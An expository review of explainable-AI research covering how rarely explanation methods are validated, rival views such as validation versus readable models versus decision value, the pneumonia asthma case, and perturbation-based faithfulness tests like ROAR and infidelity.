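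Evaluation lags even in medicine, where the stakes are high and experts are at hand. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies, published from 2017 to 2024, that applied explanation methods to scans of cancer patients. Only 193 validated the explanations in any way. Of these, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 mixed several approaches and 10 used quantitative metrics. The mixed group may include more metrics, but asking experts was clearly the usual check. A radiologist's approval shows that a saliency map is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model.

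Evaluation in cardiology looks much the same. Salih and colleagues report in the preprint of their review that 43% of the studies they examined did not assess the explanations, and 37% compared them with results in the medical literature. Comparing explanations with the literature can't establish faithfulness either, since a model may have learned something the literature doesn't contain.

### What users of the methods report

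Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, asking each about a recent project. Respondents could give several answers to a question.

| Answer | Share of 34 |
|---|---|
| Wanted the explanations to enhance trust | 58.8% |
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% |
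| Chose it because rigorous research backed it | 29.4% |
| Checked correctness by comparing explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Checked correctness with a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Checked correctness with a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check correctness | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 44.1% |

Of the eight people (23.5%) who did not check, five (14.7%) assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and three (8.8%) were unsure whether they were correct.

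Converting the survey's percentages to numbers of people gives 20 respondents who wanted to enhance trust and only four, across the whole survey, who ran a user study. At least 16 of the 20 therefore ran no user study to find out whether they had enhanced people's trust in a system.

Nevertheless, most respondents said the explanations had helped with their goals, 44.1% significantly and 32.4% moderately. Perhaps explanations are useful even to people who can't verify them, or perhaps those people can't tell whether an explanation helped. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

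The survey is small, and about 70% of respondents worked at universities. Even if the sample had been random, the estimate that 44.1% did not know how to check quality could easily be off by 17 percentage points in either direction. The sample was not random, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. The survey is better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

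### Proposed causes of the lag

Researchers have suggested several reasons why evaluation lags. The reviews and the survey can show that a suggested cause is present, but not what would happen if it changed. The best available check is whether the cause fits the pattern of what researchers test and what they don't.

One suggested reason for the lag is that researchers have not agreed on what an explanation should achieve, and this lack of agreement is well documented. Formal definitions are scarce, and measures of faithfulness conflict. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that their 34 respondents had used 40 different methods, and that mentions of feature attribution were split among 16 techniques.

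Disagreement can explain why researchers use different tests. It explains less well why a third of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed had no test beyond examples, because researchers can always test a method against the purpose their own paper claims for it. Uncertainty about the purpose can also lead to more testing of a less useful kind. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, describes a field in which researchers now test explanations against every task-independent criterion they can think of.

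Counterfactual explanations provide a partial test of the idea that evaluation lags mainly because objectives are unclear. Moshkovitz and colleagues present them as a model of a clear objective, which is to find the smallest feasible change to the input that would alter the prediction. If the idea were right, researchers should have evaluated counterfactual methods well. Yet Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Keane and colleagues whose title refers to "five key deficits" in how researchers evaluate them. A clear objective seems helpful but not sufficient.

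Another suggested reason for the lag is that nobody knows the correct explanation to compare against. A credit model's predictions can be checked against who repaid, but no data set records why the model scored an applicant as it did. Salih and colleagues say this makes correctness hard to define. This is a real problem for large models in practical use.

But researchers can make the answer known, either by explaining a model simple enough to read or by creating data that forces a model to reason in a particular way. The LIME paper already included a check on readable models. Nauta and colleagues list the papers that used each kind of evaluation, and only 25 of 361 used either approach, while about 60 compared explanations with what people expected to see. The difficulty explains why nobody has marked the explanations of a hospital's model right or wrong, but not why so few methods went through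 an easier test first.

A more familiar explanation is that user studies take a lot of time and resources. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) reports that researchers who ran such studies on real tasks found them important but time-consuming. Salih and colleagues add that every medical specialty needs its own experts. Among the 617 recent papers, about five times as many claimed a faithfulness test, which needs no participants, as claimed a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues offer only anecdotal evidence that the time and resources required deter machine learning researchers, but that is the obvious reading of those figures.

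Suh and colleagues reply that researchers also spent a long time collecting the data sets they use to measure accuracy, and that those data sets contain human biases too. This is a good answer to the complaint that human participants are biased, but a weaker one on cost, because thousands of researchers can reuse a data set after one group has built it, while each new explanation method needs new participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise in which researchers first run a study to test whether an automatic measure predicts how well people do on a particular task and, if it does, use the measure in place of further studies. This would lower the cost for tasks that many researchers share.

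Cost can't be the only reason, though, because it doesn't explain why many papers also lacked tests that run on a computer.

Many researchers also suspect that the field rewards new methods more than tests of old ones. The 77% of papers that mainly propose a method is consistent with this, but that figure covers only accepted conference papers. Showing that reviewers prefer new methods would require comparing accepted papers with rejected ones. A comparison with the rest of machine learning would also help, since the share of papers that propose new methods may be just as high there.

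Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls that a 2023 workshop he helped organise to attract papers on practical uses of explanations received few of them. This suggests that the shortage begins before peer review, although researchers may be choosing projects that they expect other conferences to accept. The role of rewards in publishing remains conjecture, but there is somewhat better evidence about rewards from users. In the survey, ease and popularity drew more people to a method than rigorous research did, so a researcher who tests a method carefully may gain few users by doing so.

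Ignorance of the problem seems a less likely cause. In 2017, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg published a well-known criticism of the field for neglecting research on people. Suh and colleagues found that 11 of their 253 papers cited it, and five of those 11 had no human evaluation, about the same proportion as in the rest. Eleven papers are too few to settle the matter, but there is no sign that reading the criticism changed what researchers did.

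The last suggested reason is that explanations look right, so people see no need to test them. Five people in the survey said almost exactly this about their own work. The habit of treating agreement with expectations as a test also appears in the reviews, where researchers often measure coherence and, in cancer imaging, rely on expert opinion. Nauta and colleagues describe saliency maps that closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without using anything the model has learned. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may take it as proof that the model recognised the bird.

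An error in an explanation is also easy to miss in ordinary use. A lender finds out that its credit model was wrong about an applicant when the borrower defaults, but nothing noticeable happens when an explanation of the model is wrong. This cause has the most direct support of the six, because some people gave it as their reason, and it would explain why even tests that take little effort are uncommon. How much of the lag it accounts for is unknown.

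### The case for letting methods come first

Moshkovitz and colleagues set out the main objection to their own position. In machine learning, methods have usually come before theory. Engineers found network designs and training procedures that worked, and theorists are still trying to explain why. Explanation research could develop the same way, with researchers trying many methods, dropping those that fail and agreeing on definitions later. Early definitions might even do harm, because many existing methods are misleading and a theory built around them could preserve their faults.

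They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress. Srinivas gives the example of ImageNet, a photograph-labelling contest that computer vision researchers accepted as a benchmark. Researchers could see whether a new network labelled more photographs correctly without needing a theory. Explanation research has no agreed way to tell whether a new method is better than the last one, so researchers can't reliably drop the failures.

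This reply is convincing about measurement, but it weakens the case for requiring a theory first. If deep learning could advance without researchers knowing why its methods worked, explanation research may not need a formal definition of "explanation" to make progress. It does need tests whose results would count against a bad method. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly accept this. They say that a problem statement needn't be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what the method explains and to whom. They also don't want researchers to stop developing methods, and they criticize only methods that claim to help people, not work that studies the inside of models for scientific reasons.

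Defenders of the methods-first approach could point out that, by the language model's count, 76% of the 617 papers in the same review claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as finding a fault in a model or improving its performance. If many of those claims are true, the field has some evidence of progress, but it lacks a common scale for comparing methods. For example, when one paper reports that a method exposed a misleading background in photographs, and another reports that a different method helped to debug a text classifier, a reader can't tell from these results which method to use.

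Adopting a measure too early is also risky. ImageNet led researchers to put much effort into labelling photographs, which was what the computer vision field wanted. If explanation researchers adopted a measure that rewarded plausibility, they would put the same effort into making explanations convincing. Nauta and colleagues hope that developers will eventually train models to score well on measures of explanation quality, which would make a bad measure even more harmful. They also cite a warning from software design research that early user studies can kill promising ideas. These are reasons to choose tests carefully, and perhaps to begin with tests that don't involve users, but they are poor reasons to release an untested method to a hospital. Before anyone relies on a measure of faithfulness, it should at least give high scores to explanations known to be correct and low scores to those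 known to be wrong.

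## Three rival views: tested performance, readable models and usefulness

Evaluating explanation methods properly could take years, but hospitals and lenders are choosing models now. Some researchers think people can decide whether to trust a model before that work is finished. Some would rely on the model's test results, others would use only models that people can read directly, and others would judge an explanation by how much it improves a decision.

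### Trust through tested performance

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that rigorous validation is a more direct way to get what people want from explanations of medical AI. Validation means measuring a model's performance on cases it did not learn from, ideally including cases from other hospitals. A similar standard applies to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood, but patients had good reason to take both because they worked.

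The history of medicine also shows that a plausible explanation can help keep a harmful practice going. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because the accepted theory implied that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

This view leaves some room for explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit AI systems for flaws and biases. Ghassemi objects to showing them to doctors as a reason to trust a system, because people may find an explained system more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, suggest that the drawbacks of explanations may outweigh their benefits once a model's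 performance is proven. They add that this is often not the case in health care, where the stakes are high and it can be hard to test a system well enough before using it.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known objection to relying on test results comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the outcome in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

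The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which calculates risk from a weighted sum of the patient's features. AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The researchers also trained a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides for a talk, that asthmatics often seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher than average,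 so sending them home because of a low predicted risk could have killed some of them.

Accuracy on past data hid the problem because the test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients. Suppose 5 in 100 asthmatics die with intensive care and 25 in 100 would die at home. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk matches the hospital's records perfectly. But the hospital needs to know their risk without intensive care to decide who can go home, and if it relies on the 5% figure, the asthmatics it sends home will face a 25% risk.

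The researchers presumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, although nobody could read the networks to check. They knew of ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they decided against the networks because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks might have learned. For example, pregnant women might also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear low-risk.

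This caution seems to have been justified. When Caruana and colleagues trained a modern readable model on one of the old data sets, it gave lower risk scores to patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains all three. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, reports a similar pattern for heart disease. The rule-based system of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so fixing only what it revealed would have left those patterns in place.

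### What a reliabilist would answer

Reliabilists think that a record of getting things right is what justifies trust. They can answer that the pneumonia researchers tested the models on the wrong task. A model can be good at predicting deaths under usual care and still be unsafe for deciding who can go home. The same model might be useful for another job, such as finding patients who are likely to die despite usual care. For admissions, the right test would be a trial comparing deaths at hospitals that follow the model with deaths at hospitals that follow current practice.

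This is a good answer about what the accuracy figures proved, but the trial it calls for would be dangerous, because it would have to send some asthmatics home to expose the model's fault. If hospitals ran the model in the background while doctors made the decisions, asthmatics would still go to intensive care and the model would still look accurate.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before a trial begins. They think a hospital can ask for both validation and explanation. They also think the comparison with drugs is misguided. They point out that only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because complex tools can fail in ways that the user has to control. If nobody knows why a treatment works, they argue, researchers should try to find out rather than make that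 ignorance the standard for new tools.

Relying on validation also assumes that researchers validate their models. The review *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* found that only a few publications tested a model on data from other institutions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* also found such tests uncommon, and warns that a model could stay accurate in a new setting while relying on different features. So validation lags, as the evaluation of explanations does, although researchers agree on how to measure accuracy.

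The pneumonia case is strong evidence for looking inside a model before a trial, but weaker evidence for post-hoc explanations. The researchers found the asthma rule in a readable model trained on similar patients and inferred that the networks had learned it too, without using a post-hoc explanation.

### Models that are their own explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to be their own explanation. A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, whereas a readable model's explanation is, as Markus and colleagues put it, guaranteed to be faithful by design. A loan officer using such a model would not have to check whether LIME had described it correctly, but she would still have to judge whether the model was any good.

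The readable model that Caruana and colleagues used is called a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where E[y] is the predicted risk, g converts the risk to a scale on which contributions can add up, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a graph of how one feature changes the score. Each fᵢⱼ is a heat map of the extra effect of two features together. In the pneumonia model, age contributes −0.25 for patients under 50 and about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the score can remove that term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the score.

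Many people expect readable models to be less accurate. Caruana and colleagues compared AUC on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Readable | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
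| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M did best on pneumonia and nearly matched the best model on the other task, but the comparison doesn't include a neural network. Caruana and colleagues say the network from the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia data, while the GA2M beat it by 0.0144. The network may have been slightly more accurate than the readable GA2M.

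Readable models seem to lose little accuracy when the inputs are a few dozen meaningful quantities, such as age and blood pressure. Cinà and colleagues add that simple algorithms can perform well when the features are carefully prepared. Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing. Researchers have tried readable designs for images too, and *The Allure of Simplicity* cites one that Rudin's group built for mammograms.

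A readable model can still be hard to understand. The pneumonia model has 56 terms. Its graph for heart rate doesn't distinguish between rates from 40 to 120, and 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0. The people who prepared the data had apparently entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. A doctor who didn't know this could misread the graph even though it describes the model exactly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites experiments in which people made no better decisions with readable models than with post-hoc explanations.

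Large language models are a bigger problem for Rudin's position, because no readable design is known to match them. A GA2M uses a fixed list of features and combines at most two of them at a time. The pneumonia data had 46 features, which form 1,035 possible pairs, and the model used 10 of those pairs. A document of 10,000 words has almost 50 million pairs of words, and the meaning of a sentence usually depends on more than two words.

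People who share Rudin's view can reply that a language model needn't make the final decision. A lender could use one to find the income and debts in an applicant's documents, then pass those figures to a readable scoring model. Nobody could see how the language model found the figures, but the loan officer could check them against the documents. This doesn't help when people want the language model's own judgement, as when a doctor asks it to suggest a diagnosis from case notes.

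### The value of an explanation for a decision

The officer who checks a figure against a payslip doesn't need to know how the model found it. This suggests a different standard for judging an explanation, which is how much it improves the decision it informs. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) presents a way to measure this improvement using decision theory.

They describe a decision by the available actions, the unknown state of the world and a score for each action in each state. In the loan case, the officer approves or rejects, the applicant would or wouldn't repay, and a correct decision scores 1. Suppose that 60 of every 100 applicants would repay. Someone who knows only this does best by approving everyone, which gives an average score of 0.60. Suppose also that a perfect reasoner, who knows exactly how repayment relates to everything in the applicants'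 files, would score 0.80. In symbols, the two scores are

R₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)] and R_X = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | X]],

where a is the action, s is the state, u is the score and X is the file. The difference, 0.20, is the most that better use of the files could add to the score of someone who ignores them. Guo and colleagues call it the theoretic value of explanation. It depends only on the decision, so researchers can calculate it before choosing an explanation method. If it is close to zero, the task is a poor one for testing explanations.

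Suppose the officer scores 0.70 when she has the file and the model's prediction but no explanation. If no other use of her decisions would score higher than following them, an explanation can add at most 0.10. Researchers can measure how much it does add with an experiment that gives explanations to only some officers. If those officers score 0.73 and the others 0.70, the explanation adds 0.03, or 30% of the possible gain. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, recommends a similar comparison for medical AI, in which everyone sees the same predictions and researchers also record time and workload.

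Guo and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from a typical post-hoc explanation. The method computes the explanation from the applicant's file and the model's prediction, so the explanation can't contain any new information about the applicant. Such explanations can help only because people don't make full use of the information they have.

They then reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME's word highlighting raised their accuracy by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08. Highlighting random words, which served as a placebo, raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10), so most of LIME's measured benefit may not have come from what LIME computed. A likely reason is that, according to Fok and Weld, the AI was far more accurate than the participants, so anything that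 made people follow it would have raised their scores.

In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that the participants' decisions didn't already reflect. A pilot study without explanations could have predicted the small effect.

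### Objections to scoring decisions

This approach requires researchers to specify the decision, but a developer often doesn't know what people will use an explanation for. Guo and colleagues suggest testing the explanation against a class of scoring rules when the right one is uncertain. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) proposes a stand-in task, and a good explanation is one that helps the listener score well on it. The listener considers situations that might be the real one and, in each, picks something to change in the hope of reversing the outcome. For example, a refused applicant might pick her debts. She would score in every situation where some change to her debts would reverse the refusal, and more likely situations would count for more.

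A deeper objection is that the score may leave out things that matter. In the comments on *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a reader imagines a loan officer who learns that an AI rejected an applicant because being trans had made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might approve the loan anyway. If the score counts only repayment, the explanation has made the decision worse, but many people would consider the decision better. Another reader points out that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably avoid an accurate system whose output she can't review. Hullman, who wrote the post, agrees that a fuller account should cover cases in which the researchers have specified the decision wrongly. This is a fair reply, but it means a low measured value doesn't by itself show that an explanation is worthless.

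### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI says only that there is a way through a maze, the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can quickly see whether the path crosses a wall. Even if the AI is less accurate than the person, the two together may do better than either would alone, which Fok and Weld call complementary performance.

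The drawn path can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that every other path fails. It would also be much less helpful if the question were which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld expect that people would then need to see the shortest path to each exit.

Most explanations in the research literature don't allow even a one-sided check. For example, if an AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the highlighting looks reasonable. To find the mistake, a person has to read the rest of the review, where the reviewer calls the film terrible.

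Fok and Weld list 29 results from experiments on AI advice. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together outperformed both the people and the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three showed one, but so did participants who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but it depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations were verifiable. The five successes also came from tasks such as mazes and question answering, which differ in many ways from predicting whether someone will repay a loan, where an officer can verify the applicant's income but not whether they will repay.

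Guo and colleagues disagree that an explanation has to make the answer verifiable. A general summary of a model's accuracy contains no information about a particular applicant, but if it shows that the model is unreliable, it may lead the officer to make better use of her own knowledge.

The two papers also measure success differently. Participants in the fake-review experiment did better with explanations than without them, but even with the AI's help they did not outperform the AI alone. The result is a success by Guo and colleagues' measure but a failure by Fok and Weld's. A lender that must leave the decision to a person needs to know whether explanations improve that person's decisions. If the lender could automate the decision, it also needs to know whether a person with AI help does better than the AI alone.

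Fok and Weld also criticise calibrated reliance as a standard, because it judges a person's choice by whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and get the same recommendation, but one repays and the other defaults. By that standard, the officer should have treated them differently, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would ask instead whether she follows the model when it is more likely than she is to be right. This is fairer to the officer but harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how accurate she and the model would each be on similar cases.

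### Useful but unfaithful explanations

Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. The justification doesn't describe how they found the answer, but it can still show that the answer is correct. In the same way, a person can check an AI's path through a maze without knowing how the AI found it.

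This view seems right when people use an explanation to check a claim about the world, such as the income on a payslip. It is wrong when they use the explanation to learn about the model. A refused applicant who is told that debt was the reason may spend two years paying it off, which won't change the decision if the model rejected her because of her postcode. An auditor looking for discrimination also needs to know what the model does. If the pneumonia researchers had received a list of sensible but unfaithful reasons, they might have approved a model whose predictions would have sent asthmatics home.

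A benefit that depends on an unfaithful explanation may also disappear without warning. Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation would stop helping if a model update broke its connection with the errors, and nobody would know without repeating the experiment. An unfaithful explanation is acceptable as an aid to checking an answer, as long as nobody presents it as the model's reasons.

### The questions of fact that divide the views

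Some of the disagreement is about values, such as what a lender owes to an applicant it refuses. Much of the rest depends on four questions that evidence could answer:

1. Can researchers test whether an explanation is correct? If they can, a hospital could use a tested method to look for patterns like the asthma rule in a model that nobody can read. If they can't, the case for readable models becomes much stronger wherever such models exist.
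2. Can researchers rank explanation methods? The argument that explanations give people grounds for trust needs some way to choose between LIME, SHAP and their many competitors. If usefulness is the right standard, the best method may change with the decision, and a single ranking could mislead.
3. Do explanations improve reliance? If they don't, doctors may be better off with a model's test results, as Ghassemi and colleagues would expect. If only verifiable explanations do, most existing methods are the wrong kind for helping people with individual decisions.
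4. Do language models change the answers? They can give reasons in plain words and point to sources that people can check, which should make their explanations more useful. But people can't replace them with readable models of similar ability, and the reasons they write may not be the ones that produced their answers.

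## Testing an explanation by changing the input

The most common test of whether an explanation is correct is to change the inputs it marks as important and see how the model's output changes. If low debt mattered most to a loan score, removing it from the file should lower the score more than removing anything else. The test needs no human participants or access to the model's internals, and a computer can run it on thousands of cases. Deciding what to change is hard, and so is knowing why the output changed.

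### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several measures of this kind. Two of them, which they credit to DeYoung and colleagues (2020), apply to an explanation that selects a few inputs as important. An attribution can take the same tests if we select its highest-scoring inputs. If s(x) is the model's score for the complete input x, and R is the set of selected inputs, then

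sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

Sufficiency is the score lost when the model gets only the selected inputs, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the score lost when the model gets everything except the selected inputs, so higher is better. For the loan applicant, whose complete file scores 1, the values are:

| Selected inputs | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
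|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Low debt | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Years in the job | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Income and low debt | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Income and years in the job | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Low debt and years in the job | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the explanation can include only one input, income is best by sufficiency and low debt is best by comprehensiveness. If it can include two, the best pair by sufficiency is low debt and years in the job, even though income is the best single input by that measure.

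An explanation that selected all three inputs would get perfect scores on both measures, so a comparison is fair only between explanations of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues also average the results over several lengths, from the top 1% of the words in a text to the top 50%.

Comprehensiveness can also miss a real cause. Suppose a lender's model deducts points from anyone who has missed a payment or gone bankrupt, and an applicant has done both. Removing just one of these facts leaves the deduction in place, so each has a comprehensiveness of zero, although either would have been enough on its own.

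Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues credit to Yeh and colleagues (2019), uses all the numbers in an attribution. It treats them as a prediction of how far the score will fall when inputs change, and measures the error:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a set the researcher chooses. If the changes are deletions, φ·I is the sum of the attributions of the deleted inputs, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall in the score. A lower value of the measure is better. For example, the attribution that measures each input alone gives income 0.5, but deleting income lowers the score by only 0.2, so the squared error for that deletion is 0.09.

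We can delete one input at a time, two at a time, or use all six of these deletions equally often:

| Attribution | One at a time | Two at a time | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input alone | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Each input removed | 0 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| Shapley value | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

Each attribution has the lowest error in one test. The "removed" attribution has no error when we delete one input at a time because that is how we computed it. The Shapley value's win is also expected, since with three inputs it has the smallest average error over the six deletions of any attribution that adds up to the full score. A researcher who chooses the deletions can therefore choose which attribution wins, perhaps without noticing. Because the inputs interact, no list of three numbers can bring the average error over all six deletions below 0.014.

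The three measures can also disagree about which explanation is best. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four inputs and three attributions for the same output, and each measure ranks a different attribution first. They argue that the disagreement comes from ambiguity in what an explanation claims, not from measurement error. An explanation that selects low debt could mean that low debt is enough for the score or that the score depends on it. A tester has to decide which claim the explanation makes before marking it right or wrong, and the choice may depend on how the explanation will be used.

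### Inputs unlike the training data

Suppose a lender sets an applicant's income to zero to simulate removing it. The file now describes someone with no income, a large mortgage and twenty years in the same job. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model was never trained to score such a file sensibly. If the score collapses, it may be because income mattered, or only because the file is unlike the training data.

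Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, chosen at random, with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Roughly 63 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost were therefore due to the altered photographs being unlike its training data, not to missing information.

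Removing almost any large set of pixels damages the output, so almost any explanation looks good on this test. Comparing the explanation with random removal helps only if both make the picture equally strange, and they may not, because scattered grey dots and one large grey patch are strange in different ways.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes a test that fills the gap with realistic content from an image generator. However, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) points out that a realistic filling can put back what the tester meant to remove. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful explanation marks the snow. If the tester removes it and the generator fills the snowy scene with more snow, the output doesn't change, and the faithful explanation fails the test. The same paper also found that with most cruder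 fillings, image models still confidently predicted a class from heavily altered pictures that contained nothing useful to predict from.

### Removing inputs and retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues' own remedy is to retrain the model, in a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
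2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the method is at finding informative pixels.

The new network learns from altered pictures, so they are now familiar to it. The researchers tested 18 versions of explanation methods on three large sets of photographs and trained five networks for each condition. They also included two rankings that do not use the model, one random and one from an edge detector. A method that describes the model should do better than both.

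The basic methods they tested all start from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and guided backpropagation computes a modified gradient that discards negative signals. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad repeat a basic method on 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared results, and VarGrad takes their variance. These are the accuracies on ImageNet after the removal of 90% of the pixels:

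| Ranking used to remove pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, with gradients | 10.41% |

Across the three sets of photographs, the basic methods did about as well as random removal or worse. This was partly because the pixels were ranked from the highest value to the lowest, so those with large negative values counted as unimportant. Squaring the values first, so that only size mattered, made the basic methods slightly better than random, which is still a poor result for methods that have access to the whole model.

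The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the method explained. *GANMEX* (2020) says that the test indicates how well a method identifies the key features of a data set, whereas removal without retraining measures a particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the limitation but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original model did not use those inputs or other inputs carry the same information. To detect the second case, they suggest removing more and more inputs until accuracy suddenly falls.

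The defence works well only for methods that pass ROAR. Suppose a credit model relies on the applicant's postcode, and a faithful explanation shows this. ROAR removes the postcode and trains a new model, which learns to use income and debt instead. If the new model predicts repayment just as well, the explanation scores poorly, even though it correctly identified the input an auditor would most want to know about.

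Retraining a model can change which inputs it relies on, even if none are removed. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when inputs such as income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, income can rank as the most important input in about half of 20 retrainings that differ only in their random starting point, and the ratio can rank first in the other half. SHAP's ranking can be correct for each model. The paper proves that with such inputs, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

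Hooker and colleagues support ROAR with an experiment that also illustrates the objection. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested a deliberately bad ranking that put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until those 12 inputs were gone, as it should for a bad ranking. But their formula adds the same random noise, in different amounts, to all 16 inputs. A linear model fitted to such data uses the 12 "uninformative" inputs to subtract the noise from the other four. The original model therefore depended on all 16 inputs, and the ranking was less wrong about the model than about the data.

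### Rewards for the wrong shape

Later work found that ROAR's results also depend on the shape of the removed area. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) recounts that this shape can reveal the correct answer. If a saliency map marks a bird exactly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network may recognise the bird from its outline. Accuracy then stays high, so the accurate map scores poorly. A successor test called ROAD fills in the removed pixels instead of retraining the network.

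Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a different bias that affects both tests. They removed 90% of each picture in a set of bird photographs, without using the model to choose which pixels to remove. After retraining, accuracy was 62% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 5% when they formed one randomly chosen rectangle. A ranking can therefore do far better than the random baseline just because the pixels removed form a block.

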